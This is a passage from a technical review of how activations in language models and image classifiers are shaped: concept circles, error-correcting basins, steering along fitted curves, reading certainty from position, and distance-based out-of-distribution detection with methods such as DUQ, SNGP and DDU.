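Estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, while curvature rose through the early layers and then levelled off. Both varied with how much a larger dictionary reduced the reconstruction error. If this error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ for a dictionary of *n* directions, a higher $\alpha$ means that extra directions help more. Across three layers of Gemma 2 2B, $\alpha$ fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. Quadrupling the dictionary would cut the error by 27% when $\alpha$ is 0.23, but by only 15% when it is 0.12.

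Zaher and colleagues predicted $\alpha$ at each layer from the other layers. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 87% of the variation in $\alpha$, and intrinsic dimension alone explained 74%. Both measures change with depth, so they might predict $\alpha$ only because they track depth. To test this, the researchers held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers. Dimension and curvature together still explained 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based on depth alone.

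Intrinsic dimension and curvature are too closely correlated in Gemma to separate their effects, so Zaher and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied the two independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly.

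These results show that the local geometry of activations has measurable consequences, but not that the activations lie on one curved manifold. Separate clusters can look like curvature under this measure. Zaher and colleagues collected 50,000 activations per layer. If a word accounts for fewer than 200 of them, the 30 nearest neighbours of one of its activations may all come from that word, but the 200 nearest must include other words. The larger patch could then miss more of the variation because it spans several clusters, even if each cluster is flat.

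### Curves for particular concepts

The claim that some concepts are represented along curves doesn't depend on how activations are arranged overall. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In a suitable plane of the activation space, the days appear in order around the circle, with Sunday next to Monday.

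A circle suits calendar arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, adding three days is a turn of 154 degrees from any starting day. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, and a model would need a separate rule for passing from one week to the next.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a curve for a quantity with many more values, the number of characters already in the current line of text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text that has line breaks at a fixed width, which requires it to track this count. The count corresponds to position along the curve, which bends through several dimensions. The bending keeps different counts apart without the very long vectors that an equally spaced straight line would need.

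A visible curve might be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's answers. To test this, both groups altered activations along these structures, and the models' answers changed accordingly.

These curves describe only one part of an activation, which also carries information about the topic, the grammar and everything else in the prompt. Activations for "Monday" therefore don't all sit at one point in the full space, and we see the circle only after projecting onto the right plane. Distance around the circle measures how far apart two days are, not whether the input is familiar or the answer is right.

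### Which claim stands

The concept-curve claim has the strongest support, because researchers have found the curves and shown that changing them affects the output. The evidence covers only a few concepts in a few models, and nobody has shown that the claim holds for most concepts.

The input embeddings of the four models that Robinson and colleagues tested do not lie on a single manifold, unless it bends very sharply. It is unproven whether activations in later layers lie on one, since the evidence comes mainly from dimension estimates, which can't distinguish one manifold from several. The claim that activations lie on many smooth pieces fits better with the findings that they cluster by word and that their local dimension varies. But that claim is also easier to satisfy, and no study covered here has identified the pieces in a language model and shown that each is smooth.

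If activations do lie on pieces of different dimension, a single threshold on neighbour distance will treat them unequally. Suppose two pieces are cubes with sides of length 1, one with 2 dimensions and the other with 20, and each contains 1,000 evenly spread activations. A smaller cube that holds ten of them has sides of length 0.1 in the first piece and 0.79 in the second. An ordinary activation in the 20-dimensional piece would therefore be much further from its neighbours, and a threshold set on the 2-dimensional piece would flag it as unfamiliar. Comparing each activation's neighbour distance with the usual distance in its region would reduce this error, but it requires enough reference activations in every region.

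## Whether networks treat natural activations differently

A shape in recorded activations is a sound basis for measuring certainty only if the network's later computation depends on it. Suppose activations lie on a circle but the later layers read only one coordinate. Distance around the circle would then describe the data correctly but predict poorly what the model does next. Estimates of dimension and curvature can't show whether the network uses the shape, because they use only the recorded points. Testing this requires moving an activation somewhere else, including to points that no text would produce, and running the rest of the network from there.

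### Circular paths through an activation

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Models usually keep writing coherent text after someone alters their activations. They propose that this happens because the layers correct errors by moving a disturbed activation back towards regions where activations from ordinary text lie.

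1. Take an activation *x* from ordinary text and a random direction *u* of length 1 at right angles to it. Draw the circle around the origin that passes through *x* in the direction *u*.
2. Pass the points of the circle through a block *f* of one or more layers, which turns the circle into another closed curve.
3. At each angle, measure how much the block lengthens the vector (growth) and how fast the output moves as the angle changes (stretching).

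$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta),\qquad \text{growth}=\frac{\lVert f(\gamma(\theta))\rVert}{\lVert\gamma(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \text{stretching}=\left\lVert\frac{d}{d\theta}f(\gamma(\theta))\right\rVert$$

Here $\hat x$ is *x* scaled to length 1. The path is at *x* when the angle is 0 and at $-x$ when it is 180 degrees. A circle keeps the length of the input fixed. Points far along a straight line would be very long vectors. In models that normalise each update, the block would add almost the same vector to all of them.

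Where stretching is low, activations a small angle apart end up closer together than pairs separated by the same angle elsewhere on the circle, so the block dampens disturbances. A basin is a region of low stretching surrounded by higher stretching. Earlier researchers described similar stable regions, where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output. The calculation uses the block's Jacobian, as the pullback Fisher metric does, but it measures the Euclidean length of the change a few layers later rather than the change in the predictions, so the values still depend on the choice of coordinates.

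### Growth around natural activations

At most layers, growth is modest around a natural activation and much higher further along the circle. In several layers, the activation itself sits on a small peak inside this low-growth region. To see how specific this pattern is to natural activations, Finlayson and colleagues made three kinds of synthetic activation. The first kind points in random directions, with lengths like those of natural activations. They made the second by shuffling each coordinate's values among the natural activations, which keeps every coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. They drew the third from a Gaussian with the same mean and full covariance matrix as the natural activations.

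The random directions fall outside the low-growth region. The shuffled and Gaussian copies fall inside it but not on the small peak, although some in Qwen are on a very small one. At many layers, the block shortens these copies.

This shortening is unlikely to be an accident. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and the block adds a vector of length 3. If the two are at right angles, the result has a length of 10.4. The added vector shortens the activation only if the cosine between them is below −0.15. That is more than nine standard deviations below the average cosine between unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions.

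Growth alone separates natural activations from the Gaussian copies well at many layers. The table gives the AUROC across the 13 to 15 layers tested in each model.

| Model | Best layer | Median layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.555 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.928 | 0.618 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.830 | 0.478 |

The best figures are somewhat inflated because they come from picking the best of many layers on a small test set. But even the median layer does far better than guessing.

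The copies have the same mean and covariance as the natural activations, so their average squared Mahalanobis distance from a single centroid is also the same. A detector that uses this distance would rate the average copy as ordinary, although the network's layers treat it differently because they respond to structure that the mean and covariance don't capture.

That structure might be fairly simple. Osman and colleagues found that activations cluster by word, and a single Gaussian fitted to many clusters puts many of its samples in the gaps between them. Copies drawn from a separate Gaussian for each word would be harder to distinguish from natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues used only a single Gaussian, so their result is weaker evidence against methods that give each class or cluster its own centroid.

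They also inserted synthetic activations at different depths and followed them through the remaining layers. The growth of these activations gradually approached the natural rate, which they interpret as the layers moving the activations into more natural regions. This fits the error-correction hypothesis, but normal growth is a weak sign of recovery, because an activation could end up in a region typical of text without being a sensible continuation of the prompt.

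### Barriers between activations

Stretching differs between natural and synthetic activations when the circle passes through two activations and the block has several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 of Llama. Between two natural activations, stretching rises to a peak, called a barrier, so the block pushes the points on either side of it apart. Two synthetic activations usually lie in the same basin, with no barrier between them. Stretching at a single activation does not separate natural activations from synthetic ones.

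Finlayson and colleagues scored each pair by the height of the barrier, counting a shared basin as zero. On 128 new pairs, the score distinguished natural pairs from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.963 for Llama, 0.984 for OLMo and 0.938 for Qwen.

Euclidean distance does not account for barriers. Two activations on opposite sides of a barrier can be as far apart in a straight line as two in the same basin, but the layers enlarge the first gap relative to the second. The barriers are also more consistent with activations lying on many pieces than on one smooth surface. Finlayson and colleagues expect the structure to be more complex for very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, which may share a low-dimensional manifold.

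None of these tests separates right answers from wrong ones. A model produces natural activations whether it wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia or correctly names Canberra. The natural activations also came from two large, general collections of text, so the tests don't show whether activations from unfamiliar text would be less natural.

### Steering from one basin to another

If basins matter to the model's behaviour, moving an activation into a different basin should change the output. Finlayson and colleagues first tried this with refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They found two basins at many token positions along the direction that separates refusals from ordinary replies. When they moved only the activation for the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer, and later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin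 without further steering. These results illustrate the effect on a few prompts and don't give a success rate.

They measured the effect more carefully by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. The usual method adds the difference between the centroids of Chinese and English activations, multiplied by a fixed strength. Their adaptive method chooses a strength for each token, so that the activation lands where stretching is lowest in the neighbouring basin. An oracle gives an upper limit by trying different strengths and keeping the best result for each token. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no language.

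| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, not Chinese | Other web text, Chinese | Other web text, not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The adaptive method finds its target without using the output, so its success is evidence that the basins affect behaviour. But its gain over a tuned fixed strength is small. Measured by the rate of non-Chinese tokens, it closes about a tenth of the gap between the fixed strength and the oracle on Wikipedia, and a little over a third on other web text.

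### Fitted curves and straight lines

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested structures finer than basins. These are the curves along which a model arranges ordered concepts, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues had found. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages.

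For each task, they fitted two curves. To get the activation curve, they averaged the layer-28 activations of all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. To get the output curve, they did the same with the predicted probabilities, using the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_a\sqrt{p_a q_a}}$$

This measure contains the same sum as the Fisher–Rao distance, so the two always rank pairs of predictions in the same order. The output curve for weekdays is also a loop. When the model assigns most but not all of the probability to Friday, most of the rest goes to Thursday and Saturday.

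Wurgaft and colleagues then moved activations from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from all the days. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn, whereas on the straight line probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

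The table compares the two kinds of path. The correlations measure how well distance between activations matches distance along the output curve. Departure is the sum over the 50 steps of $-\log\sum_a\sqrt{p_a q_a}$, where *p* is the model's prediction and *q* is the nearest point on the output curve. A path that never leaves the output curve has a departure of 0.

| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curve | Departure, straight line |
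|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The departures exaggerate the advantage of steering along the curve, because the two methods differ in more than the shape of the path. Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 directions with the most variance and left the rest of the prompt's activation intact. Replacing the rest may itself have made the outputs of straight-line steering less natural.

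A second experiment avoids this problem by working backwards from outputs to activations. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, it matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. The search covered only 32 of the highest-variance directions, so activations far from the natural ones might produce the same outputs.

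The model can also build such a structure while reading a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 nouns from a random walk between neighbouring squares. Distances along the fitted activation surface again correlated closely with distances along the output surface (0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances). Moving an activation along one axis of the surface changed the predicted position along one axis of the grid and barely changed it along the other.

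They report an even larger difference, 0.99 compared with 0.06, for a small network that predicts frames of a video game. But in that test they calculated the "output" probabilities from the activation's distances to points on the fitted curve, so some of the agreement comes from how the probabilities were calculated.

### Nested circles and output entropy

A smaller experiment, on layer 70 of Llama 3.1 70B, is more directly about certainty. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the weekday questions by the number of days to add: 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 or 16–20. The model's predictions were less certain for larger numbers. Each group had its own circle of days, and the circles formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles moved the prediction through the days in order, and output entropy was higher on each successive circle.

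An activation's angle around the circle therefore corresponds to the predicted day, and which circle it lies on corresponds to how concentrated the prediction is. For example, a prediction of 90% for Friday and 5% for each neighbouring day has an entropy of 0.39. A prediction of 50% for Friday and 25% for each neighbour also favours Friday but has an entropy of 1.04. The distance around the circle between these two predictions would be zero, so a score that uses only the angle would miss the difference.

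Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this geometry could be used to adjust a model's confidence. But they describe only the trend, without giving entropy values or the share of right answers on each circle. The circles also differ in the size of the number added, so the position across them might represent that number, and entropy might rise because larger sums are harder. In that case, a score fitted to weekday sums could be wrong for questions that are hard for other reasons.

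### Means and spreads in number series

To study certainty more precisely, we need a task in which the right amount of uncertainty is known. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a bell curve with a chosen mean and standard deviation. The model has a single token for each of these numbers, so we can compare its next-token probabilities directly with the bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities closely matched the curve.

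The entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\log\sigma+1.42$, so doubling the spread raises the entropy by 0.69. Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and then varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. At layer 14, each series of activations formed a smooth, bent curve. Position along the curve for varying spread therefore corresponds to output certainty.

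They next tested whether the two curves act independently. If the curves did, we could predict the average activation for any mean and spread by starting where the curves cross and adding one displacement for the mean and another for the spread. These predictions did not match the real activations. The displacement that corresponds to "less certain" therefore differs between a mean of 500 and a mean of 300, and a direction fitted at one mean may misjudge certainty at another.

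Probes for the mean showed a similar limit. Nine probes, one for each mean, together identified the right mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. But when Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to tell 300 from 350 and applied it to other neighbouring pairs, it did worse the further the pair was from 300 and 350. The mean is easy to read at any one place on the curve, but the direction that encodes it changes along the curve.

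The model also became temporarily less certain when the evidence changed. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched to numbers with a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, but its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Meanwhile, the activations passed through a region of high entropy as they moved from one region to another.

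An ideal statistician who assumed that all the numbers came from one bell curve would predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196 after 300 numbers from the new source. By then, the model had settled near a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster and faster.

Finally, they steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. A step halfway along the straight line to the activations for 700 produced the right mean but a much wider spread. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread closer to 100. The straight-line step was meant to change only the predicted mean, but it also made the prediction less certain. Extra uncertainty after steering can therefore come from leaving the region of natural activations, even if the prompt is no more ambiguous.

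### Removing an entropy-aligned direction

These three studies come from overlapping teams at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, so they aren't fully independent. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), by a different group, casts doubt on how far models depend on such geometry. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked at value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes from one token to another. They gave models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word to label. A simple probability model gives the exact uncertainty that should remain after the examples.

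In four models, including Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-7B, position along the main direction of variation in the last layer correlated with the exact entropy at about 0.65 to 0.80 in absolute value. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the vectors used in attention, the correlation was only 0.03. A score based on this position would therefore work only for some model designs.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether Pythia-410M needs the direction. At five layers, they found the main direction *u* from 200 prompts and removed it from every value vector *v* while the model processed 300 other prompts:

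$$\tilde v=v-(v^\top u)\,u$$

Removing the direction reduced the correlation between position along it and the model's output entropy from 0.27 to 0.07. Calibration, measured by how closely the model's entropy followed the exact entropy, changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions left the geometry intact and slightly improved calibration. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the model's inference but does not perform it.

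The experiment shows that no single direction at those layers is indispensable, but the wider geometry could still play a causal role. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in entropy, so most of the information must have been elsewhere even before the cut. The cut also changed only the value vectors, so each token's residual stream could still carry information past them. If later layers correct disturbed activations, as Finlayson and colleagues propose, they might also have reversed some of the cut's effects. Pythia-410M was also poorly calibrated to begin with. Its entropy was off by 0.44 bits on average, compared with less than 0.1 for small transformers trained specifically on such inference tasks.

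The results are also compatible because moving an activation and removing a direction test different things. Suppose ten directions each carry a tenth of a signal that later layers add up. Removing one direction lowers the total by only a tenth, but moving an activation along a curve that involves all ten can change the whole signal. The steering experiments show that some changes of position are enough to alter a prediction, while Agarwal and colleagues show that a network can keep its uncertainty roughly right without one particular direction.

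### Reading certainty from position

A score based on a position that the model doesn't use can still work, but changing the model can make it unreliable. In the altered Pythia-410M, a score based on the removed direction would have lost nearly all its connection with entropy, although the model's calibration had barely changed. Further training or steering might also break the connection, so anyone who uses such a score would have to check it again after changing the model.

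The meaning of a position also depends on the kind of question. In the number series, the same displacement can correspond to different changes in certainty at different means, and in the weekday task the circles may reflect the size of the sum. A practical score would need separate calibration for different regions, or a curve fitted to each kind of question. This is feasible when the possible answers are weekdays or numbers in a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder for abstract concepts, because nobody has a list of their values to place along a curve.

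Even a well-fitted position mainly indicates output certainty, which we can often calculate from the predicted probabilities without looking inside the model. In the number series, the next-token probabilities already show the spread. Reading it from layer 14 would help only if layer 14 contained information that the probabilities lack, such as doubt about a later part of the answer. Neither Sarfati and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues tested this.

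Position matched the truth in the number series because the model had inferred the right bell curve from plenty of evidence. If a model were confidently wrong, its activation would also lie in the low-entropy part of the activation curve. Researchers could test whether position reveals more than output certainty by comparing questions with equally concentrated predictions and checking whether activations for right and wrong answers lie in different places.

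## Whether distance detects unfamiliar inputs

An activation's position along a fitted curve mostly indicates how certain the output is, while its distance from past activations should indicate how familiar the input is. Researchers have tested this use of distance longest in image classifiers. The standard test has three steps.

1. Train a network on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and fit the distance score to the activations of the training images.
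2. Compute the score for CIFAR-10 test images, which played no part in training, and for images from a second dataset with different classes, such as the pictures of house numbers.
3. Measure how well the score separates the two groups, usually by AUROC.

The result depends heavily on the second dataset. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) sort images unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet into four groups: near (photographs of similar things), far (such as close-ups of textures), extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic (simple artificial images, including imitations of a failed sensor).

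Two datasets can also differ in more than their classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts, in which new classes appear, from covariate shifts, in which the classes stay the same but the images look different. If the second dataset has new classes and is also blurrier, a score can separate the two datasets by blur alone. A high AUROC would then be poor evidence that the score detects new classes.

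### Rankings across networks and shifts

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, half computed from the network's outputs and half from the activations in its second-to-last layer. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch with three training methods, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. Each network learned to classify one of four sets of small photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, or TinyImageNet.

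They used CLIP embeddings to sort the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far, separately for each training set. The house numbers, for example, are mid for the CIFAR networks but far for TinyImageNet. They then ranked the scores by how many unfamiliar images each would accept, averaged over all thresholds. They left out familiar images that the network misclassified, so flagging ordinary mistakes did not improve a score's rank.

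The table lists the scores that most often ranked first or statistically tied for first. The last row is for a different task, separating the network's right answers from its wrong ones on familiar images.

| Condition | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |
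| Network's own errors | GEN, highest class probability | GEN, highest class probability |

Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and GEN is a variant of entropy. Both use only the output, and the study also counts pNML as output-based. CTM compares an activation's direction with that of the predicted class's centroid. fDBD measures an activation's distance from the boundaries between classes. NNGuide combines energy with similarity to the nearest training activations. Kernel reconstruction error resembles the ViM residual but applies a non-linear transformation before fitting the subspace.

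On VGG-13, output-based scores did best on near shifts, but activation-based scores overtook them as the images became less similar. On the transformer, the scores that did best most consistently on mid and far shifts measured how far an activation lies outside a fitted subspace. The 22 scores did not include plain *k*-th-neighbour distance, so NNGuide is the only evidence here about nearest neighbours.

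Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the leading group, even when the activations were scaled to unit length. Scaling still improved it in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer. On ImageNet, the scaled version was the best score more often than any other (34% of comparisons, against 6% for the plain version), so the best score for small photographs may not be the best for larger ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct their pairwise tests for the number of comparisons, so the leading groups in the table may leave out scores that are just as good.

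### Choosing a score from the geometry of the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these differences to neural collapse. As a classifier trains, its activations for the training data tend to gather tightly around their class centroids, and the output layer's weights line up with those centroids. On a measure of misalignment, where lower means more collapsed, VGG-13 scored 0.03 to 0.13 and the transformer 0.85 to 1.27. Strong collapse favors scores that rely on the centroids, such as CTM.

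If geometry determines which scores work, it should be possible to choose a score without any unfamiliar images. To test this, researchers fitted a predictor to eight measures of collapse in the VGG-13 networks. They then used it to shortlist about eight scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The performance gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using CTM, the strongest fixed choice.

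That comparison overstates the shortlist's benefit because it assumes that someone can find the best of the eight afterwards. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer baseline. Compared with these, the predicted shortlists reduced the shortfall by 36% for near and mid shifts and 65% for far ones. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlists did no better than random ones. The method seems to work only between closely related convolutional networks.

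### Training recipes and ordinary mistakes

Training also affects detection, even when the architecture is fixed. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average detection improved as classification accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as those that blend pairs of training images, also compress the activations, so the activations for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

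The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and score accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing energy, had the best average rank but varied widely between recipes. Neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with their values on training images, were steadier. Krumpl and colleagues recommend these steadier scores for heavily regularised networks. They tuned some scores on a validation set that included unfamiliar images, so those scores may do worse when no such images are available for tuning.

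They also checked whether the scores merely pick out images that are hard for the network to classify. The table gives AUROCs across the 56 networks and four groups of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Right or wrong answer | Correctly classified or unfamiliar | Misclassified or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| *k*-th neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
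| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Neighbour distance and GRAM distinguish unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones nearly as well as from correctly classified ones. Both are poor at finding wrong answers, and GRAM does no better than guessing. The highest class probability finds wrong answers well but often confuses misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

This explains part of the disagreement between benchmarks. For a network with accuracy *a*, the AUROC over all familiar images is a weighted average of the last two columns:

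$$\mathrm{AUROC}=a\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{misclassified}}$$

At 76% accuracy, this gives 0.88 for neighbour distance and 0.85 for the highest class probability. If the table's figures stayed the same, the highest class probability would overtake neighbour distance at about 91% accuracy. Output-based scores therefore look better on easy classification tasks and in tests that leave out misclassified images, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's test does.

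### Feature collapse

If a network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar image the same activation, any score computed from that activation will be the same for both, so a better distance formula can't help. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It differs from neural collapse, in which the activations of familiar images from the same class cluster tightly, because a network can form such clusters and still place unfamiliar images outside them.

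Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the activations almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, so training didn't reward the network for keeping them.

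van Amersfoort and colleagues show with a simpler example why ordinary training allows this. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, each from a standard Gaussian, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second coordinate. If its activations leave that coordinate out, the input (1, 1000) has the same activation as (1, 0), although it lies a thousand standard deviations from the training data.

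Earlier layers may still contain the lost information, which is one reason to combine scores from several layers, as Lee and colleagues did and GRAM does. But the layer that contains this information may also show many irrelevant differences between inputs, and nobody can tell from familiar images alone which differences matter.

### Training networks to preserve distances

Around 2020, researchers began to change the training instead. Their aim was a network *h* that satisfies a two-sided Lipschitz condition, often called bi-Lipschitz:

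$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\le L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, with positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the activation. The lower bound prevents feature collapse by keeping different inputs apart. An upper bound isn't enough, because a network that gives every input the same activation satisfies it perfectly.

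van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, DUQ, gives each class a centroid $e_c$ and classifies an image by the largest of the values

$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $W_c$ is a learned matrix for the class, *n* is the length of the centroid and $\sigma$ sets the scale. With $\sigma=0.1$, an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a value of 0.61, and one of 0.09 gives 0.01. If all the values are small, the image fits none of the classes, which ordinary class probabilities can't express.

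To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty during training that pushes the squared length of the gradient of $\sum_c K_c$ towards 1. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, a penalty that only discouraged large gradients left the network's certainty high in regions without data. Penalizing small gradients as well fixed this, but van Amersfoort and colleagues say they can't fully explain why. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the gradient of one quantity has only one direction, so the penalty doesn't directly prevent collapse along the other 3,071 directions.

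Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, use a different constraint in their method, SNGP. It relies on residual layers, which add an update *g* to their input: $f(x)=x+g(x)$. Suppose that *g* multiplies the distance between any two points by at most *c*, where *c* is less than 1. By the triangle inequality, the update can shrink or stretch the original gap by at most a fraction *c*:

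$$(1-c)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\le(1+c)\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on *g*. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. During training, SNGP rescales any matrix whose norm is too large.

SNGP also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training activations. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training point, the variance at distance *d* is $1-e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Liu and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. If nothing is known about the right labels outside the training domain, the safest prediction there is an equal probability for every class, and to make that prediction the model must measure how far an input is from the training domain.

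A third method, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021), keeps the ordinary output layer. It uses residual layers and spectral normalisation, and fits a Gaussian to each class's activations after training. The density of an activation under these Gaussians measures how familiar the input is, and the entropy of the class probabilities separately measures ambiguity between classes. DUQ and DDU are still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes both.

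### The limits of the Lipschitz guarantee

The bounds multiply from layer to layer, so they become weak in a deep network. With $c=0.1$, three residual layers keep distances between 0.73 and 1.33 times their original size. With $c=0.9$ and 12 layers, the number of residual layers in SNGP's image network, the bounds are $10^{-12}$ and about 2,200 times the original distance. A network could satisfy them and still map two very different images to almost the same point.

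Practical networks often lack even this guarantee. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most researchers set *c* above 1 because it works better, even though this removes the lower bound. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) notes that SNGP leaves out batch normalisation, a rescaling step that can itself stretch distances.

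Another limit is that no training method can stop a network from giving some different inputs the same activations when the layer has fewer dimensions than the input. Every continuous function from a space to one of lower dimension maps some different points to the same point. A ResNet-50, for example, usually takes in an ImageNet photograph as 150,528 numbers and represents it with 2,048 in its penultimate layer. Liu and colleagues note that distances can survive a large reduction in dimension, but this holds for restricted sets of points, such as a manifold of natural images, and unfamiliar inputs may lie outside that set.

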